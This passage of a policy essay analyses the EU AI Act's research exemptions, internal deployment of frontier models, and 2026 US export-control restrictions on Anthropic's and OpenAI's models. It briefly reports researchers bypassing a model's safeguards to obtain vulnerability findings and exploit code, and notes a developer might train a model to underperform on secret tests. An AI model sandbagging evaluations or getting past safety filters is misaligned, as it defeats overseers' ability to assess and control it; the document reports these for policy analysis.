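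The ban on possession is harder to defend. A model can gain new abilities after its release when connected to better software, so a laboratory's legal model could become illegal without the laboratory changing it. The laboratory would also need to possess the model to test whether it had a forbidden trait. Congress could solve this by letting approved laboratories keep such models under strict security for safety research. As the sponsors describe the bill, researchers would have to rely on the new federal agency eventually making an exception, and could go to prison if they misjudged whether a model was legal.

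## The EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research

The research exemptions in the EU's AI Act depend on what a model is for and what its developers do with it. This makes it harder for a university group to tell whether the Act applies to its model than whether California's SB 53 does, which the group can find out by calculating the model's training compute. A model hundreds of times too small for SB 53 might still come under the Act once its developers put it online.

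### Risk tiers and two exemptions

The Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). According to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024), it divides systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and tools for marking exams or choosing whom to hire. Providers of chatbots and some other systems mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The remaining systems, such as the student's cell counter, carry almost no duties unless somebody turns them into something like a diagnostic device.

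Two paragraphs of Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempt research. Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model that people built and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It would cover a model that a laboratory builds for an experiment and uses for nothing else.

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption applies to companies as well as universities, but it does not cover testing "in real world conditions."

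Under the Act, placing something on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

The reasons for the exemptions are in recital 25. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide judges but don't bind them.) According to the recital, the EU AI Act should "respect freedom of science" and "should not undermine research and development activity". The recital also narrows Article 2(6), because it says the Act still applies to any other system that people use for research.

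The Act doesn't define scientific research. The EU's chemicals law defines it for its own purposes, so Wyber (2026) slightly overstates the case in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* by writing that no EU law defines the term in its binding provisions. The European Commission has proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Wyber expects this definition to become a reference point for other laws if legislators adopt it, but it wouldn't automatically apply to the AI Act.

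### A university publishes its model

Suppose a university group trains a model to mark school essays, which is a high-risk use. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers the group's work while it trains and tests the model in the laboratory. The group then posts the model online with its paper, as leading machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to do.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that this last step may bring the group under the Act. Article 2(6) covers research systems that someone has "put into service" but doesn't mention placing them on the market. Article 2(8) stops applying once the model is on the market, and offering it as a free download can count as placing it there. The Act separately exempts open-source systems, but not high-risk ones.

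If the exemption does not cover a research group's high-risk system, the group becomes a provider, with duties designed for companies. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its data and design choices, and keep the system accurate and secure. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million. A doctoral student who wrote most of the code may leave after three years, and somebody else would have to keep managing the risks of a model the group no longer uses.

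Wernick and Meding set out three objections to their own view. The first is that EU law protects freedom of science as a fundamental right, so judges shouldn't read the Act's silence about publication as a decision to regulate it. They reply that legislators protected science through the Act's exemptions, and that these don't cover everything scientists do.

Another objection is that a university isn't engaged in commercial activity when it shares a model. The Commission's guide to EU product rules says this depends on the circumstances, including how regularly and why someone supplies the product, and that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't normally count as commercial. Wernick and Meding think "commercial" covers professional activity in general, partly because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. This argument is weak because that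 exemption concerns people who use AI systems, so it is little evidence of how the Act treats those who supply them.

The third objection is that the Act is a product safety law and research isn't a product. The reply is that the Act also protects fundamental rights, which makes it broader than ordinary product safety law. That is true, but it doesn't show that every upload is a product.

The objection about commercial activity seems strong for a group that posts a model once, alongside a paper, and does no further work on it, but it is weaker for a group that maintains the model for years, offers it to schools and has a company as a partner. Many projects fall in between. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and it is unlikely to hear such a case until the high-risk rules apply.

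*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They thought a public release probably couldn't have research as its "sole purpose", because anyone can then use the system for any purpose.

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* suggests publishing only the model's weights and limiting their use to research, as do Wernick and Meding. The high-risk duties apply to systems, and a model becomes part of a system when developers add components such as a user interface. The group could therefore post its weights but not an online demonstration where teachers paste in essays. But the line between a model and a system is unclear, and a research-only condition may not help if the dangers are obvious.

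These precautions have drawbacks. A demonstration lets people without programming skills test a model and find its mistakes, so leaving it out makes the research harder to check. A research-only licence also isn't normally an open-source licence, because open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. A group that adopts a research-only licence could therefore lose whatever protection the open-source exemption would have given it.

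Wernick and Meding also claim that the research exemptions don't cover banned uses of AI, so even private experiments on them might be illegal. The Act's text doesn't support this well, because Article 2(6) says that the Regulation "does not apply" to pure research systems and makes no exception for the bans. Researchers who study emotion recognition in a laboratory are probably safer than Wernick and Meding suggest, at least until they publish a working system.

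### When a university model counts as general-purpose

Publishing only the weights helps much less if the model is general-purpose, because the Act regulates such models directly. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The 7-billion-parameter model that falls far below California's threshold would meet these criteria if it generated text, since its training took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

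The duties for most such models are fairly light. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models released under an open-source licence need less documentation. The heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, far more than most universities can afford.

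Many academics modify somebody else's model instead of training their own. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, complain that the Act has no precise threshold for when this makes them providers. The Commission's guidelines do suggest that it happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which very few student projects come close to using.

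Academics' clearest protection is Recital 109, which says that people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research shouldn't have to comply with the duties. But judges don't have to follow a recital, and it can't override the Act's articles. Pistillo argues that Recital 109 conflicts with one of them, Article 2(6), which requires that research be the sole purpose of both developing and using a model.

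### A hospital tries a research tool on patients

In another case, a university hospital builds a tool that looks for early signs of stroke in brain scans. Researchers first test it on old scans from patients whose outcomes they know. Article 2(8) exempts this work from the Act. The researchers then run a trial in which doctors see the tool's warnings while treating patients. Article 2(8) does not exempt the trial, because it is testing in real-world conditions.

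The hospital might rely on Article 2(6), whose exemption does not exclude real-world testing, and argue that it built the tool only to answer a scientific question. But if doctors act on the warnings, the tool is also helping to treat patients, and research is no longer its sole purpose. The argument is even weaker if the hospital hopes to license the tool to a manufacturer.

A silent trial, in which the tool analyses scans as they arrive but doctors never see its results, is harder to classify. Nobody's treatment changes, so the trial resembles a laboratory test. However, Bizzaro and Napolitano read the exemption as ending once a system is used "in a real environment with real data", which would exclude even a silent trial. That reading seems too strict, because the main danger of testing a tool in a hospital is that somebody will rely on it.

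A trial that loses the exemption can still go ahead under Article 60 of the Act, which lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions if they meet certain requirements. They must submit a testing plan to the national authority, and participants generally have to give informed consent. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. Researchers can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a test programme under official supervision.

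The original Act offered the Article 60 procedure only for listed high-risk uses, such as exam marking, and not for high-risk products, such as medical devices. A hospital could therefore lose the exemption without gaining access to the procedure, although medical-device law had its own rules for clinical studies. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, extended the procedure to medical devices and several other kinds of product.

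There is a much better case for regulating the hospital trial than for regulating an upload of research weights. A tool that misses a stroke can kill a patient, and one that gives false alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment. But hospitals already expect ethics committees to review such trials, and the AI Act risks adding a second review of much the same questions. Bizzaro and Napolitano worry about this kind of overlap in medicine, and about small research centres without compliance staff, but their position paper doesn't measure the delays.

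### An AI company keeps its best model inside

In the last case, an AI company trains a very capable model and doesn't release it, but its staff use it to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls this internal deployment. Many safety researchers worry about it because AI systems that design their successors could advance faster than people can check them. When Pistillo wrote his analysis, OpenAI was aiming to have an automated research intern by September 2026. The company has since said it met this goal.

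Pistillo argues that the Act applies because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company whose employees in Paris use the model would seem to meet this description. The Act also covers foreign companies if people use the output of their systems in the EU, so keeping the model on an American server might not be enough to avoid it.

The company's lawyers could answer that this wording applies to AI systems. The Act regulates general-purpose models only once someone places them on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company that never releases its model could claim that this exclusion applies indefinitely.

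Pistillo replies that a model can't do much research until the company connects it to software, data and computing power, which creates an AI system. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market.

This matters because the Act's duties for systems would achieve little on their own. A tool that helps with AI research isn't on its list of high-risk uses, and the duties that address catastrophic risks apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act would therefore do little about the company's model unless it covers the model itself.

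Pistillo's reply also depends on a recital, recital 97. He rejects the academics' argument from recital 109 because a recital can't override an article, but a company could make the same objection to his argument. He has a partial defence, because judges may use a recital to interpret an unclear article. But recital 97 also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could say its research fits this description, though a regulator could reply that designing the next product is essential to selling it.

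The company can also argue that Article 2(6) exempts its model because the model does scientific research. Pistillo thinks this works only in a narrow set of cases. Research must be the model's only purpose, so a general-purpose model that also helps the legal department wouldn't qualify. Recital 25 also treats "product-oriented" research separately, which suggests that work on a company's next product isn't scientific research under Article 2(6).

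Pistillo distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by analogy with the EU's chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats work on developing a product or process as a separate category. By analogy, small experiments to understand how models work would be scientific, as would training a model to have a known fault in order to study it. Work on using computer chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in a company's current systems, would be product-oriented.

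Pistillo admits that the analogy has problems. Some pure science, such as particle physics at CERN, is enormous, so size is a poor test. Purpose isn't much better, because a discovery made out of curiosity may become the basis of the next commercial model. The GDPR's recitals also define scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work, which a company could cite in its favour.

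The phrase "sole purpose of scientific research and development" could therefore burden academics and protect large laboratories. The group with the essay-marking model wants other people to use its work, so it may lose the exemption by publishing. If the university's lawyers are cautious, it will take the demonstration offline. The company keeps a far more powerful model to itself and can at least argue that it is still doing research. If its lawyers are cautious, it will prepare a memo on why the Act doesn't apply.

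Legislators still reasonably treated release as important, because developers can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a system on sale affects more people than one in a laboratory. But release is a poor guide to the dangers of AI that helps build more powerful AI, since those dangers can arise before customers have access to the model. California's SB 53 deals with this more directly by requiring large developers to address the risks of using their models internally.

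The Act partly addresses internal use. Companies that follow its code of practice for general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess a model's dangers throughout its life, including before release. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of risk. This should bring some scrutiny to models that companies eventually release, but it may not help with models they never intend to sell.

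### Declaring a system not high-risk

A research group might also use the exemption in Article 6(3). It lets a provider declare that a system isn't high-risk, even though its use is on the high-risk list, if the system doesn't pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also have a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human decision, and it can't profile people. A tool that turns handwritten exam answers into typed text might qualify. The essay-marking model probably wouldn't, because it makes the assessment itself.

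Providers classify their own systems, subject to some checks. A provider must write down its reasons before releasing a system, register it in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. Unlike the FDA with food ingredients, European authorities will at least have a list from which to choose systems to inspect.

The omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to include a short summary of why the system isn't high-risk, or name the countries where it is available. They must still say which Article 6(3) conditions they rely on. The change saves little work, since providers have to write the full assessment anyway, and it makes bad arguments harder for outsiders to notice.

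The exemption in Article 6(3) is less useful to academics than it looks. A group that thinks its upload isn't a commercial activity has no reason to register as a provider, and registering might look like an admission that the Act applies. The exemption could also be narrower than many providers expect, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

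### Late guidelines and later deadlines

The Commission had to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, with a list of examples, by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline, as Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* reported. A senior official had signalled the delay a week earlier and said the guidance needed to offer legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

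The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines won't be binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A researcher who follows them could still lose in court, though a regulator would find it awkward to punish someone for relying on the Commission's own advice.

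These guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, not what counts as research. Participants in the Commission's consultations also asked for more detail on how to use the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations. Wernick and Meding had asked for the same thing a year earlier, and suggested that legislators could instead amend the Act to protect publication.

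In the omnibus, legislators changed dozens of provisions but left the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) as they were. They simplified paperwork for small companies and extended some of this relief to medium-sized ones. Wernick and Meding had argued that public research institutions deserved similar treatment because they also have few lawyers and administrators. But the new definitions cover only enterprises, so a public university with a handful of compliance staff will generally not qualify.

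Researchers did get more time. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
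| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as exam marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans could affect academics who release image generators. According to the omnibus, the bans shouldn't stop anyone from developing the technical ability to generate images. But people who place a generator on the market must include reasonable safeguards if it could foreseeably produce the banned material, even if they release it under an open-source licence. For a group that posts an image model without safeguards, the bans are now a more immediate problem than the high-risk rules.

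### One law, 27 countries

National authorities will enforce most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and some countries were slow to set up these authorities. The omnibus cites these delays and missing technical standards as reasons for the new deadlines. It also warns that late guidance could lead to "uneven application of the rules across Member States".

Differences between national authorities matter more to universities than to the largest AI companies. The omnibus makes the AI Office, a part of the Commission, the only supervisor for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so such a company will mostly deal with one office in Brussels. A project that involves hospitals in Italy, Poland and Ireland may have to deal with three national authorities, and one of them might see a silent trial as laboratory work while another demands a testing plan. The omnibus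 says the AI Office should have enough specialist staff, but it can't guarantee that each country will hire enough of its own.

Countries can also punish the same mistake differently, because the Act lets each one decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies. A state university could face a large fine in one country and none in another, while a private university in the second country might still be fined. The rules on testing image generators may vary as well, so safety researchers will have to check what their own country allows. The ban on AI-made child abuse material has an exception for people with a legal defence under national law, and the omnibus says this includes legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban.

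European privacy law shows that such differences can last. The GDPR applies across the EU but lets countries write some of their own research rules. Ireland's Health Research Regulations of 2018 made explicit consent a standard requirement for using personal data in health research, unless a committee grants an exception. Denmark's Data Protection Act of the same year lets researchers use health data without consent if a study is of significant importance to society. A study linking the hospital records of a million people may be routine in Denmark but need a committee's permission in Ireland.

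Bizzaro and Napolitano think the GDPR's research rules have been more of a formality than a help, especially for small institutions and health research, and they expect the same of the AI Act. The comparison is useful, but the GDPR explicitly lets countries set different rules for research, whereas Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act use the same wording everywhere. The Court of Justice could make their interpretation uniform with a single judgment, although someone would first have to pursue a dispute long enough to get one.

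### Enforcement so far

The first reported enforcement test of the EU's AI rules involved AI companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered it in October, in a report on the Commission, Anthropic and OpenAI. The incidents tested a different part of the Act from the one that worries academics.

Researchers can't yet be fined for publishing a high-risk research system without the required paperwork, the penalty Wernick and Meding warn about. The duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, and a system already on the market by then is mostly exempt until its developers significantly change its design. Researchers who publish before the deadline therefore have an incentive to stop fixing the system's faults, because they may have to comply if they keep improving it.

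## US federal control of frontier models in 2026

The EU's research exemptions are hard to interpret, but they are public. In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing any criteria, and it has kept secret the framework it then wrote for reviewing future models. Officials were worried about hackers rather than academics, but their order against Anthropic covered every foreign national, including a large share of the graduate students in American computer science departments. The main legal protection for university research probably didn't protect those students' access.

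### Exports that never leave the country

Export controls require people to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department runs the system for products with both civilian and military uses.

The rules also apply inside the United States, because people can take what they learn there abroad. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose, but students on visas do.

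Commerce can act quickly because its regulations let it tell a single company that a product needs a licence, without publishing a rule first. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts that require public notice and let people challenge an agency in court for acting arbitrarily. Export controls therefore already had the exception that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* said AI licensing would need.

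### The exclusion for fundamental research

In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was collecting useful science from American universities, and some wanted to restrict what foreign students and visitors could see. A National Academies panel concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication was a minor source of leaks compared with other channels. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it government policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Officials who needed to keep research secret were supposed to classify it. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

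The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. The export regulations likewise exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A university can therefore let a student from any country work on most of its projects without a licence. It can lose the exclusion if it gives a sponsor a veto over publication, but it can let the sponsor check a paper for trade secrets.

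Researchers can mostly apply this exemption themselves, and they know in advance what would make them lose it. But it covers the results of research and not every input. Under a note in the regulations, controlled technology stays controlled when someone releases it to researchers for use in fundamental research. If a chip maker lends a laboratory its controlled designs, the laboratory may be free to publish what it learns but still need a licence to show the designs to a foreign student.

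This limitation is awkward for academics who study frontier models, because the models belong to companies.

### What Executive Order 14409 promised

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

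Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Developers could use it to ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to powers under that section, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already had under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Commerce could therefore use its export powers ten days later without formally breaking the order.

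The order doesn't exempt research, perhaps because a voluntary scheme didn't seem to need an exemption. It doesn't mention fundamental research or change the exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also doesn't define "covered frontier model". A university group can calculate whether its model meets the state laws' compute threshold, but has no way to check it against the NSA's secret hacking test. A small model that a security laboratory trains to find software flaws would be far below the state thresholds and might still score well on that test.

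Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains that the 30-day period comes before a developer releases a model to *other trusted partners*, not before public release, as press reports said. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. It also names AI developers as the only outside group that helps design the framework. Officials could still have invited universities and independent researchers, but they didn't have to.

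### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who could use it to defend their own systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce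 Department sent the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several, including a competitor's, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

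Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after they began. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for its research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

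Anthropic admits that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These false positives affect users rather than developers, and professional computer security researchers are likely to notice them most.

The suspension of Anthropic's product lasted 18 days, while NIH's suspension of tuberculosis projects had no reported end after more than 17 months. Both suspensions rested on vague fears. But unlike a tuberculosis laboratory, Anthropic had a product with hundreds of millions of users and plenty to offer the officials who could restore it.

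### A request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

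OpenAI agreed. The next day it gave the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release.

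| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it acted | Export control directive | Request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody outside the company | About 20 companies at first |
| Start and end | 12 June to 30 June | 26 June to 8 July |
| Published criteria | None | None |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best model offline. An official quoted by Axios said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause its release. A company that knows this has a good reason to accept the next request, so OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

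### A framework nobody can read

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the president that the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

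Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

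On 30 October it refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of 30 withheld records, which come to 60 pages:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority;
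- 28 messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

According to the dates on those messages, officials were still clearing partners more than two months after GPT-5.6 became widely available, so the June arrangement apparently continued in some form. The partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. If those lists are the only source, a university that isn't already an important customer has little chance of early access. Outsiders can't check this because the partners' names are also secret.

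Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists other things the public doesn't know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. By early December there was no report of a court ruling on whether the government could keep the records secret.

### The September accord

The government has been more open about its agreement with the largest companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on some.

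By 31 December each company is supposed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says one purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

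*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs' pledges are still voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules.

The accord places no burden on universities but gives them little, since none of its commitments with a deadline concerns access for academics or other independent researchers.

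### What the restrictions meant for research

A doctoral student from India at an American university might study how Fable 5 behaves when its instructions conflict, and plan to publish everything she finds. Her experiments would be fundamental research, so the export rules would not restrict her results, and she could discuss them with anyone.

Access to Fable 5 is a separate matter. Anthropic developed the model commercially and keeps its weights secret, so it isn't the product of research intended for publication. The student uses it as an input, like the chip maker's designs. The directive, as Anthropic described it, covered all access by any foreign national and made no exception for research. On 13 June she could have kept writing her paper but could not have run another experiment with the model. Her American supervisor also lost access, but only because Anthropic had no way to distinguish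 American users from foreign nationals.

Her university might argue that she never received controlled technology, because she only types questions and reads the answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. This argument is reasonable, but the answers themselves may contain controlled information. An article in Just Security explains that a foreign adversary doesn't need a model's weights if it can get the public interface to produce such information. Commerce doesn't appear to have explained publicly which theory it relied on, so a university lawyer can't tell how far the next directive might reach.

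The exclusion works much better for models that universities build themselves. If the student's group trained a model and intended to publish its weights, the export rules would not cover it. They also would not cover a model that a company had already published for anyone to download. Academics who want to be safe from another directive therefore have a reason to study open models. But the most dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in companies' closed models, which most need independent study.

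Nobody appears to have documented a case in which the June restrictions stopped a university project, made a foreign student lose work, or caused an independent safety study to fail. The damage may have been small, because the controls lasted 18 days in the summer and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But no agency collects reports of interrupted experiments, and a student who switched to another model would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

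The directive's terms barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own model, including some who presumably worked on its safety. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff were also foreign nationals and would have needed an exception to continue.

The longer-term risk is a chilling effect. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which users were foreign nationals and to prepare for controls on any developer's frontier models. A university that followed this advice would have to check students' nationalities before letting them use a new model. It might find it simpler to keep all foreign students away from the newest models without the government asking it to, as happened with human subjects review.

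The Amazon team did what safety researchers are supposed to do by reporting a flaw, and the government responded by forcing the model offline. An academic who depends on a company's goodwill for access might now hesitate to report another. However, Anthropic fixed this flaw within weeks and opened a public programme for reporting others, so the episode may have encouraged as many reports as it deterred.

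### The government's case

A model that can find flaws in software can help hospitals and banks fix them, but it can also help criminals shut down payment networks and water supplies. Administration officials wanted to give defenders time to prepare. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told Axios that Fable had to stay "locked down" until the government's own national security systems were hardened, which might take a few weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* explains that the staggered release was similarly meant to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments got the model.

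The official's explanation partly answers Anthropic's point about weaker models. Banning Fable while leaving those models online makes no sense if the government feared only the handful of vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It makes more sense if the government feared everything the underlying model could do without safeguards, because a small flaw in the safeguards was a warning that somebody might find a bigger one.

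The administration also maintains that it has avoided heavy regulation. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", its scheme is voluntary, and the government gets early access for at most 30 days. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, out of concern for innovation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

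The government told Protect Democracy that it was keeping the framework secret because disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and the privacy of presidential communications and legal advice. Another argument for keeping the tests secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid being covered.

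In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export control lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the case for speed persuasive and describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. Export controls have always covered software and knowledge as well as objects. If Fable had been about to give foreign hackers a dangerous new tool, a public consultation would have been absurd.

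### The charge of arbitrariness

The argument for speed is strongest in the first few days, when officials facing a possible emergency can't be expected to publish criteria right away. It is harder to justify having none six months later. Keeping the test questions secret is also easier to defend than keeping everything else secret. The government claimed it couldn't separate out any releasable part of the 60 pages, but a sentence on whether universities can be trusted partners, or how a developer can dispute a decision, would be of no obvious use to a hacker.

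*Transformer* called the June decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government based it on one report rather than a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly notes that Commerce acted before the classified tests the president had just ordered could have been ready, and that the order gave the department only a consulting role in developing them.

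According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in reporting this, and it doesn't say when the researchers reached their view. If the account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that the directive treated as inadequate.

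None of this proves that the government was wrong about Fable, since officials may have had classified evidence that they didn't share with Anthropic. But outsiders, including researchers who want to predict the next decision, can't tell whether the 12 June decision was a well-judged precaution or a false positive.

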